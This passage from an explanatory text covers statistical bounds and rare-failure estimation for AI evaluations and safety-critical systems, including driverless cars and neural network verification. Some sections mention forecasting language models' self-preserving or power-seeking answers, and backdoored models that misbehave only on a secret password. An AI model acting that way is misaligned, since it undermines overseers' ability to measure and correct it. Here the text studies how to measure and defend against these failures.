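The proof uses e^(*sd*), where *s* is a positive number and *d* is the amount by which a score exceeds its expected value. Hoeffding showed that the expected value of e^(*sd*) is at most e^(*s*²/8) for any score between 0 and 1. Because the scores are independent, these expected values multiply, so e^(*sD*), where *D* is the sum of all the *d*s, has an expected value of at most e^(*ns*²/8). If the average score is too high by at least *t*, then *D* is at least *nt* and e^(*sD*) is at least e^(*snt*). The probability that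 a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level, which here is at most e^(*ns*²/8 − *snt*). Choosing *s* = 4*t* minimizes this bound, giving e^(−2*nt*²), and the factor of 2 covers averages that are too low.

Suppose an evaluator wants an average score within one percentage point of its true value at 95% confidence. In Hoeffding's inequality, setting 2e^(−2*n* × 0.0001) equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 40/0.0002, or about 18,400 cases. For pass-or-fail results, the central limit theorem gives an approximate requirement of 9,604 cases, even at a success rate of 50%, where the results vary most. Hoeffding's number is larger because the inequality holds for every distribution of scores and every sample size.

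Because Hoeffding's inequality is so general, its bound is nearly useless with few cases. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in its first ten attempts at "The Last Ones", and the inequality gives that average a margin of about 14 steps. The margin is also wider than necessary for rare failures, because it is the same whether a system fails half the time or almost never.

### Error bars in AI evaluations

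Binomial intervals and Hoeffding's inequality both assume independent cases, but the questions in a benchmark (a standard test set) are often related. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied the statistics of surveys and experiments to language models, treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions.

If a reading test has 1,000 questions, ten on each of 100 passages, and a model gets either all ten questions on a passage right or all ten wrong, the test provides only 100 independent results. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from its true value, is then √10, or 3.2, times what the usual formula gives. For clusters of *m* questions, with a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same cluster, the variance, which is the square of the standard error, is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With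 a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors that allow for clusters can be more than three times as large as the ones evaluators usually report.

Running a model several times on the same questions creates clusters too. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the variation in an AI agent's behaviour from the uncertainty in its benchmark score. With *Q* tasks and *R* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

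(V + W/*R*)/*Q*

Here V is the variance of the success rate from task to task, and W is the average variance from run to run on the same task. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of all tasks and 30% of the time on the others, V is 0.09 and W is 0.15. One run on each of 100 tasks then gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and ten runs on each give 3.2. Reducing the standard error below 3.0 requires more tasks, however many runs each task gets.

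The six longest tasks in AISI's main set of cyber tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If they were a random sample of long tasks, the zero-failure calculation would still give a 95% upper bound of 39% on the share of such tasks that the model cannot reliably complete. AISI warns that a larger sample could raise or lower its estimate of how long a task the newest models can handle.

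Human scores can be uncertain for the same reason. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compared models with only five people on 37 reasoning questions. Its best estimate placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for the small samples of questions and people and for variation between runs, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that GPT-5 was at the 86th percentile or higher. Variation between runs contributed the least to the uncertainty.

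Giving two models the same questions can reduce the uncertainty about which is better. *TraceDance* (2026) tested nine models on 107 benchmarks built from records of real agent use. It estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which thousands of times draws 107 benchmarks at random from the original 107, allowing repeats, and recalculates every score. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% of the tests (interval 28.7% to 38.2%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29.3% (24.8% to 34.0%). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference ran from 1.7 to 6.6 points, and Claude came first in 99.9% of the draws. A draw with many hard benchmarks lowers both scores but has much less effect on the difference between them.

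The same method shows that some league tables rank models whose differences could be due to chance. In *TraceDance*, neighbouring models from second to fifth place did not differ significantly, so the data do not settle their order. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found much the same when it compared ways of predicting whether an agent will complete a task. Of 240 results for methods that look inside the model, 91 were worse than random guessing, but only 21 had intervals entirely below the level of guessing. If the methods were only as good as guessing, about six results would have such intervals by chance.

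### Conformal prediction

Someone who relies on a single prediction may want a margin of error for it, which an average error rate does not provide. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which provides this margin with almost no assumptions about the model.

Suppose a model estimates the sale prices of houses. The user collects 99 sales that were not used to train the model, called calibration cases, and gives each a score, here the size of the model's error in pounds. If the 90th smallest score is £30,000, the user reports a range of £30,000 above and below the model's estimate for the next house. This range has a 90% probability of containing the true price.

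This is because the next house's unknown error, when added to the other 99, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, provided all 100 houses come independently from the same distribution and no errors tie. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. In general, for *n* calibration cases and an error rate of *α*, the user takes the score whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 cases, the lowest possible error rate is 1%, which means using the largest score. An error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases.

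The argument holds regardless of how the model works. A poor model produces large errors, so its ranges are wide, but they still contain the true price 90% of the time.

That 90% is an average over houses. If 80% of houses are ordinary and the rest are unusual, such as converted lighthouses, the ranges could contain the price of every ordinary house but only half of the unusual ones, since 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. The user can calibrate separately for unusual houses, given enough of them, but this helps only with groups that somebody has thought to define. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues have proved that, without further assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual case and still give usefully narrow ranges. This matters to doctors because, as *Science of Safe AI* notes, each new patient may be unlike the patients in the data.

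The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. For a particular set of 99, the share of future houses whose prices fall within the range could easily be 87% or 93%.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be "extremely improbable", which they usually take to mean no more than about one in 10⁹ flight hours. A system with a constant failure rate λ has probability e^(−λ*t*) of running for *t* hours without failing. If λ is 10⁻⁹ per hour, this probability falls to 0.05 after about 3 × 10⁹ hours, so a single test system would have to run without failure for over 340,000 years to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than that. A thousand copies running side by side would need more than 340 years, and if the software changed, the earlier hours might no longer count.

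In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical method of testing could confirm such a rate for software. They also considered two apparent ways around the problem. One is to record the times between failures as programmers remove faults, fit a curve to those times, and extrapolate it. But as the failure rate approaches 10⁻⁹, the gaps between failures become as long as the test the curve was supposed to replace.

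The other is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the system follow the majority. Suppose that each of three versions fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in any hour, a rate that testing can feasibly confirm. If their failures are independent, the probability that two fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. This calculation does not hold if the failures are not independent. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Confirming that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as confirming the reliability of the complete system.

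Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, using Bayes' rule. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system will survive another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in a million of surviving the next 10⁹. An assessor who, after a test of realistic length, believes the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour must have largely believed it before the test.

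### What prior knowledge adds

Assessors often know something about a program before testing begins, such as a proof that it meets its specification or long experience of simple systems from the same developer. Bayes' rule can combine this knowledge with the test record, but it requires a credence for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend a complete distribution. Littlewood, Strigini, Peter Bishop and others developed conservative Bayesian inference so that the assessor has to state only one or two beliefs. The calculation then uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

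For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a system has no faults that could ever make it fail, and have no view about the failure rate if it does. Let *x* be the probability that a faulty system survives the *t* hours of the test. By Bayes' rule, a system that has passed the test survives another *t* hours with probability

(0.9 + 0.1*x*²)/(0.9 + 0.1*x*)

The minimum value of this is 97.4%, when *x* is about 0.49. Before the test, the assessor could claim only 90%, and an assessor with no prior knowledge would reach 50% after it. The test helps because a fault serious enough to threaten the next *t* hours would probably have caused a failure in the first *t*.

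A record of tests is much less useful for predicting failures in the distant future. If the test lasted *t* hours, a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000*t* hours would almost certainly escape it and would very probably cause a failure within the next 10,000*t*. Over such long periods, the guaranteed probability of no failure falls back to almost 90%, the figure the assessor started with. That figure is a degree of belief, so a sceptical regulator can reject it without disputing any test result. The method's advantage is that the disagreement is then about one stated number and the evidence for it.

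### Deaths and driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. About 1.09 people were dying for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to establish, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires observing nearly a hundred deaths.

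Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but theirs assumes no deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reported in August 2026 that Waymos had been involved in three fatal collisions and were not considered at fault in any of them. In two of the collisions, a human driver struck an empty Waymo from behind, and in the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown against a Waymo.

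Three fatal collisions in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 1.1 per 100 million, with an exact 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.2. Waymo's true rate could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth of the national rate of 1.09 to almost three times as high. The comparison is also rough, since the national figure counts people killed instead of collisions and includes freeways, which Waymo's analysis leaves out. Excluding collisions that were not the Waymo's fault would reduce the count to zero, but many human drivers in fatal crashes are not at fault either, so a fair comparison has to apply the same rule to both. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

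The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, where average human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. The count may rise because Waymo marks a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report, but the exact confidence interval for a count of three extends only to about nine. For crashes with any injury, Waymo reports an 82% reduction. It raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police, and its confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty in that estimate. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

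Waymo sometimes claims more than this. In September 2026 it called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The words "at least" allow for crashes that injure several people, but 841 is an estimate of how many more crashes human drivers would have had than Waymo did, and the true difference could be lower. Results for single cities also need care. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes after 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so Waymo would have had about a 15% chance of having none even if it were no safer than human drivers.

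The mileage also combines many versions of Waymo's software, since splitting it by version would leave too few miles for each. It comes from city streets in places with hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had mapped those streets beforehand. Waymo makes a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, rather than using this record.

If deaths fell in proportion to serious injuries, Waymo's cars would already be preventing some deaths. That is plausible, because speeding and drunk driving are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars do neither. But the ratio of deaths to serious injuries comes from crashes between human drivers, and three serious crashes are too few to show whether it also holds for Waymo.

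## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Waymo's record contains three serious crashes to count, but a language model may have failures that never occur in testing and still occur every day in use. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability 10⁻⁸ per query, independently. A test of a million queries has a 99% chance of missing the failure, but a service that answers a billion queries a day will produce about ten such answers daily. The probability of at least one failure in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 99.995% for a day's traffic. By the rule of three, a test of a million queries with no failures shows only that the failure rate is at most 3 in a million, which allows up to 3,000 failures a day.

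Estimating a small failure probability *p* by counting failures takes many random runs. With *n* runs, the relative error (the standard error divided by *p*) is about 1/√(*np*), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If *p* is 10⁻⁹, that takes about 10¹¹ runs. Several methods need far fewer runs, but they depend on assumptions about how failures occur.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the failure common in a simulation and corrects for the change. If a case *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and *q*(*x*) in the altered simulation, a failure in that case counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. For example, a failure that the simulation produces a thousand times too often counts a thousandth as much. The average has the correct expected value as long as every possible failure can appear in the simulation.

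For example, suppose a machine fails only if all six of its sensors fail at once, and each fails independently with probability 1/20. The machine's failure rate is (1/20)⁶, or 1 in 64 million. If the simulation raises each sensor's failure probability to 1/2, the machine fails in about one run out of 64, and each failure is counted as (1/10)⁶, or one millionth, of a failure to correct for the change. An analyst who does 64,000 runs will see about 1,000 failures, enough to estimate the true rate with a relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need 64 billion runs for the same precision. The failure rate in this example can be calculated without a simulation, but the method also works when the parts interact in complicated ways.

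Now suppose that a power cut, which has probability 10⁻⁷, also disables all six sensors. The true failure rate is then more than seven times as high. If the analyst leaves power cuts at their natural rate, the 64,000 runs have less than a 1% chance of including one. If they include none, the analyst will still report roughly 1 in 64 million, with the same small margin of error as before.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers to a fixed query. The researchers shift the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from this unsafe version. In one variant, the unsafe version writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. This keeps the sampling probabilities closer to the original model's, which makes the estimate less variable.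 The estimate could still easily miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version also rarely gives.

### Splitting

Splitting divides the path to a failure into stages, each of which is fairly likely once the previous one has happened. Physicists developed it around 1950 to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. Suppose a shield has nine layers, and a particle that reaches any layer has a 0.1 probability of getting through it. A physicist simulates 10,000 particles at the first layer, and about 1,000 get through. The physicist then simulates another 10,000 starting at the second layer, with the positions and speeds of the particles that got through the first, and repeats this for each remaining layer. Multiplying the nine proportions gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁹ for the probability that a particle gets through the whole shield.

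Each proportion has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 10,000)), or 3%. For independent estimates, the squares of the relative errors add up, so the product of the nine proportions has a relative error of √9 × 3%, or 9%. This takes 90,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ for the same error.

The calculation assumes that the physicist knows the stages and estimates each one independently. But the 10,000 particles at the second layer are copies of about 1,000 survivors, so an unrepresentative set of survivors distorts every later stage. Suppose one particle in 100 million enters a hairline crack that runs through all nine layers. The true probability of getting through is then eleven times as high, but the first 10,000 particles have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one that enters the crack. Copying the other particles doesn't help, because the copies start outside the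 crack.

Most systems have no visible layers, so analysts need a score that measures how close a run is to failure. They repeatedly discard the lowest-scoring runs and make randomly varied copies of the rest. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs no unsafe version of the model. The original model writes all the answers, and the method periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the failure. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling. But if a dangerous answer looks harmless until its last few words, no score of unfinished answers will identify it.

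### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Engineers who design flood defences often have a century of records but need to know the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years. They use extreme-value theory, which describes the largest of many independent observations. Its central theorem is that if this maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the number of observations grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of observations above a given level falls roughly linearly as the level rises. An engineer can fit a line to the highest floods on record and extend it.

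*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by researchers at Anthropic, estimates the risk of language model failures too rare to observe in testing. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, each query has some probability of producing a given behaviour, called its elicitation probability. This gives testers a number for every query, even if none of the answers they saw was harmful. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

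On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the highest probability by a constant factor. For instance, if the highest elicitation probability is about 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent halves at each step, so the line predicts 10⁻² among 10,000 and 10⁻¹ among 100,000.

To check such forecasts, they had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then used the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely each query was to produce one particular harmful sentence, without sampling any answers. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

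The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the first figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

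Forecasts were better in a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also tested how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were wrong by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those where the model had never favoured the bad answer in the test.

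All these forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and none covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but that is untested. The line would not hold if rarer failures had a different cause. For example, if one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that activates a separate fault, a test of 1,000 queries will probably include none of them, and its ten highest scores will then contain no information about the fault.

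### Estimating rare outputs from inside a model

The methods so far could treat the system largely as a black box, but others extrapolate from a network's internal calculations. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared these with importance sampling on small language models of one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the input was random. Each input was a string of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. The methods had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token, with probabilities ranging from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once. Wu and Hilton obtained reference values from about 4.3 billion runs.

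They tested four methods.

- The first importance-sampling method calculates how much each possible input token tends to raise the target token's score, and draws the helpful ones more often. It treats each position in the input separately.
- The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
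- Quadratic logit decomposition records the network's final activations and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. By treating the parts as independent, it can combine any first part with any second part, turning *n* samples into *n*² artificial ones.
- The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same value for every token. Importance sampling had the advantage of finding real inputs that produced the target, whereas quadratic logit decomposition assumed an independence that was only approximately true. The position-by-position method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

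This ranking partly depended on the scoring. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rare event and returned zero, which Wu and Hilton's error measure could not handle. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference values. Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those values in practice. They proposed a measure that accepts zeros and added a splitting method that works on the network's activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting because its estimates are usually too high.

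Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated probability has a relative error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds, since they come from a fitted distribution of activations that may not match the real one.

Importance sampling fails if the input that causes the failure is too hard to find. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 binary digits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, and a search can't approach one in small steps, because changing one character of the input scrambles the output completely. But treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of the chosen output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶,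 without any search. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password, that password could be just as hard to find. Extrapolating from the model's activations on ordinary inputs would not help either if the password activates a part of the network that those inputs never use.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, wants to estimate such probabilities without searching for examples. Its researchers use heuristic arguments, in which they start by assuming that quantities are independent and revise the estimate when they find structure that links them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. About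 three million samples are then enough to estimate this probability roughly, whereas observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

This estimate would be far too low if the three conditions had a common cause. If some event with probability 10⁻⁹ makes all three hold, the catastrophe is a billion times more likely than calculated. Each condition's own probability would rise by at most 0.1% of its value, far too little to detect in three million samples. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the search for links between the conditions was thorough.

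ARC's researchers want estimates that follow from a network's structure instead of from a sample of its outputs. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs checked, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. ARC's kind of estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because without a separate structural explanation there is no reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

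ARC's matching sampling principle is, roughly, the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets such an estimator be as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. The principle is unproved, and ARC has not yet formally defined which estimators count. In 2025 its researchers reported methods that matched sampling on several problems with random components, such as estimating the share of directions in space that satisfy a set of randomly chosen inequalities.

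*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a neural network with random weights without running it on samples. The method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs, calculates how each layer changes them, and corrects for departures from a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that it beats sampling for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, once the layers are wide enough. In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

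The method also estimated the probabilities of rare outputs, around 1 in 570,000, with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 sample runs. Plain sampling would need about six million runs for the same accuracy.

These networks had random weights, so there was little hidden structure to miss. Training creates structure, and Wu and colleagues leave open how to handle trained networks and networks designed by an adversary. They expect that an estimator for these would need a record of how the weights came about. An adversary could, for example, design a network that fails only when given a secret password. Such a failure has no near-misses, but the weights must contain whatever recognises the password, so an estimator that reads them could in principle account for it. Nobody has shown how to do this for a trained language model.

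ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This training can lower the estimate by removing the causes of catastrophe or by moving them into structure that the estimator doesn't account for. The plan therefore needs an estimator that stays accurate even when the model is trained to lower the estimate, and no such estimator exists yet.

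## Guarantees calculated from a model of the system

ARC has to search for structure in a trained neural network because nobody designed that structure. Engineers who build a system from parts they understand can write down its possible states, the steps between them and the probability of each step. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the probability that the system ever reaches a bad state. The answer is exact for the model, but it applies to the real system only if the model is accurate.

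### Probabilistic model checking

Suppose each attempt at a task fails with probability 0.01. A failure crashes the system with probability 0.1, and otherwise the system tries again. Let *x* be the probability that it eventually crashes. After a harmless failure the system is back where it started, so its probability of crashing is *x* again:

*x* = 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9*x*)

The solution is 0.001/0.991, or about 0.10%, and it covers runs with any number of retries.

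Now suppose the failure probability depends on a network connection. It is 0.01 when the connection is good and 0.05 when it is bad, and nobody knows how often it is bad. The connection is nondeterministic in the computer scientist's sense, while the failures still happen by chance. Model checkers combine the two in a Markov decision process, in which an imaginary opponent makes every choice that has no probability and chance settles the rest. Here the opponent does most damage by making the connection bad every time:

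*x* = 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9*x*)

The crash probability is therefore at most 0.005/0.955, or about 0.52%. This holds for any pattern of good and bad connections, even one that responds to earlier failures. Assuming that the connection is bad half the time, at random, would give 0.31%, but the crash probability could be higher than that if the connection were bad more often.

A larger model has one equation for each state, and the opponent's worst choice can differ from state to state. Model checkers such as PRISM usually solve the equations by repeated substitution. For the bad connection, starting from *x* = 0 gives 0.5%, 0.5225%, 0.5235% and so on. These values are always too low, so a program that stops early understates the risk. A safer program also starts from *x* = 1 and reports both the low and high results. Starting from *x* = 1 gives 5%, 0.725%, 0.533% and so on, which are always too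 high. The main obstacle is the number of states, since 40 parts that can each be working or broken have about a trillion combinations.

Both results assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If failures come from a broken part, every retry fails too, and the system is certain to crash eventually. Even with a good connection, the crash probability is then 1%, ten times the original answer.

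### Invariants and supermartingales

A proof by invariant, like the one for the counter that stays even, does not require listing the states. The invariant must hold in every starting state, remain true after every step and rule out a violation.

A supermartingale is the probabilistic counterpart of an invariant. It can bound the probability of failure in a system that has a small chance of failing, where no invariant can prove failure impossible. The prover gives every state a danger score of zero or more. Failed states must score at least 1, and from any other state the expected score after the next step must be no higher than the current score. The probability of ever failing is then at most the starting score.

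If each run stops as soon as it fails, the expected score cannot rise above its starting value. Failed runs score at least 1 and the others at least 0, so the probability of failure is at most the expected score, and therefore at most the starting value.

For the system that retries, let the score be 1 for a crash, 0 for a finished task and 0.006 for the state before an attempt. With a bad connection, the expected score after an attempt is 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006), or 0.00527. With a good one it is 0.00105. Both are below 0.006, so the crash probability is at most 0.6% however the connection changes between attempts. Checking this takes only arithmetic, so a reader doesn't have to solve an equation or trust the person who chose the scores.

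The method also works when there are too many states to list. Suppose a queue starts with one job, and at each step it grows by one job with probability 1/3 or shrinks by one with probability 2/3, until it is empty. Let a queue of *n* jobs have the score 2^(*n* − 20). Adding a job doubles the score and removing one halves it, so the expected score after a step equals the current score (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1). The score starts at 2⁻¹⁹ and is 1 when the queue has 20 jobs, so the probability of ever reaching 20 jobs is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1 in 524,000. The exact probability is about half that.

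Finding a suitable score is usually the hard part, and researchers now train neural networks to do it. Another program must then prove that the trained network meets the conditions in every state.

### Bounds on what a neural network can output

Most tools for verifying neural networks use bound propagation. They start with a range for each input, calculate a range for each unit in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output.

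Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One ReLU unit receives *x* + 1, another receives *x*, and the network outputs the first unit's value minus the second's. The first unit's value is between 0 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so the output must be between −1 and 2. But the output is always between 0 and 1. The calculated range is too wide because it allows the first unit to be at its lowest while the second is at its highest, which no single *x* can cause.

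If the requirement is that the output never falls below −0.5, this range is inconclusive. The tool can then split the problem at *x* = 0. When *x* is below 0, the second unit is off and the output is between 0 and 1. When *x* is above 0, the first unit is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. The output never falls below 0 in either case, which proves the requirement. This is called branch and bound. With many units, there can still be too many cases to check in practice. Better tools postpone the splitting by keeping formulas as well as ranges. For *x* above 0, they record the units' values as *x* + 1 and *x*, whose difference is exactly 1.

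*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 such tools from 11 teams. Each of the 3,618 tasks, grouped into 30 sets, consisted of a network, a range of inputs, a requirement on the outputs and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 sets and 8 teams for the previous year. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. The team behind the runner-up, vibecheck, had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months.

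The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its size is a poor measure of how hard the tasks were. Some tasks let an attacker change one pixel, and others allowed slight changes to all 150,528 input values. One of the oldest sets of tasks uses networks of only 300 units that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. The contest's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had about 70,000 parameters. The team that proposed them had cut them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify.

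The best tool, α,β-CROWN, was tested on another set of six networks, all trained in a way designed to make them easier to verify. Four sort small photographs into ten categories and two sort them into 200. One of the ten-category networks classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network's correct answer would stay the same if an attacker changed every colour value by up to 2/255 of its range. For another ten-category network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN left 5% of the 60,000 tasks undecided after spending 1,000 seconds on each.

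The contest also included chatbot tasks, in which a language model turns a sentence into numbers and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses 30 numbers to classify it, such as by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools try to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains the known rewordings of a question. A proof does not cover the language model, which might place a new rewording outside the box.

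Tools in the contest lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one, because a false proof of safety is much worse than no proof. Some tasks contained planted counterexamples that were hard to find, to catch tools that reported false proofs. Many tools calculate with exact real numbers, but the network runs on a computer that rounds, so a tool's result can differ from the network's actual output for inputs very close to the limit. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the permitted range. If the input was valid but its output missed the violation by less than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the result did not count against another tool that reported a proof.

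### Randomised smoothing

Two of the competing tools can fall back on conformal prediction for networks too large for exact methods. Randomised smoothing also works for large networks, because it uses only their answers. The user makes many noisy copies of an image by adding a random amount to each colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and reports the class that the network gives most often. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that no change to the image smaller than a radius R can alter the most probable class:

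R = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the network gives the top class for a noisy copy, and *p*₂ is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If *σ* is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

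Changing the image by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*. Among all networks that give the top class with probability 0.99 before the move, the worst case is a network with a flat boundary between the classes, perpendicular to the direction of the move. Its probability of giving the top class after the move is Φ(2.326 − *r*/*σ*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of the standard bell curve below *z*, and this is the minimum for any network that starts at 0.99. With *σ* = 0.5, the minimum is 91% for a change of 0.5 and 50% for a change of 1.16.

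If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 allows an attacker to change any one value completely, or to change all 150,528 values by only 0.3% each.

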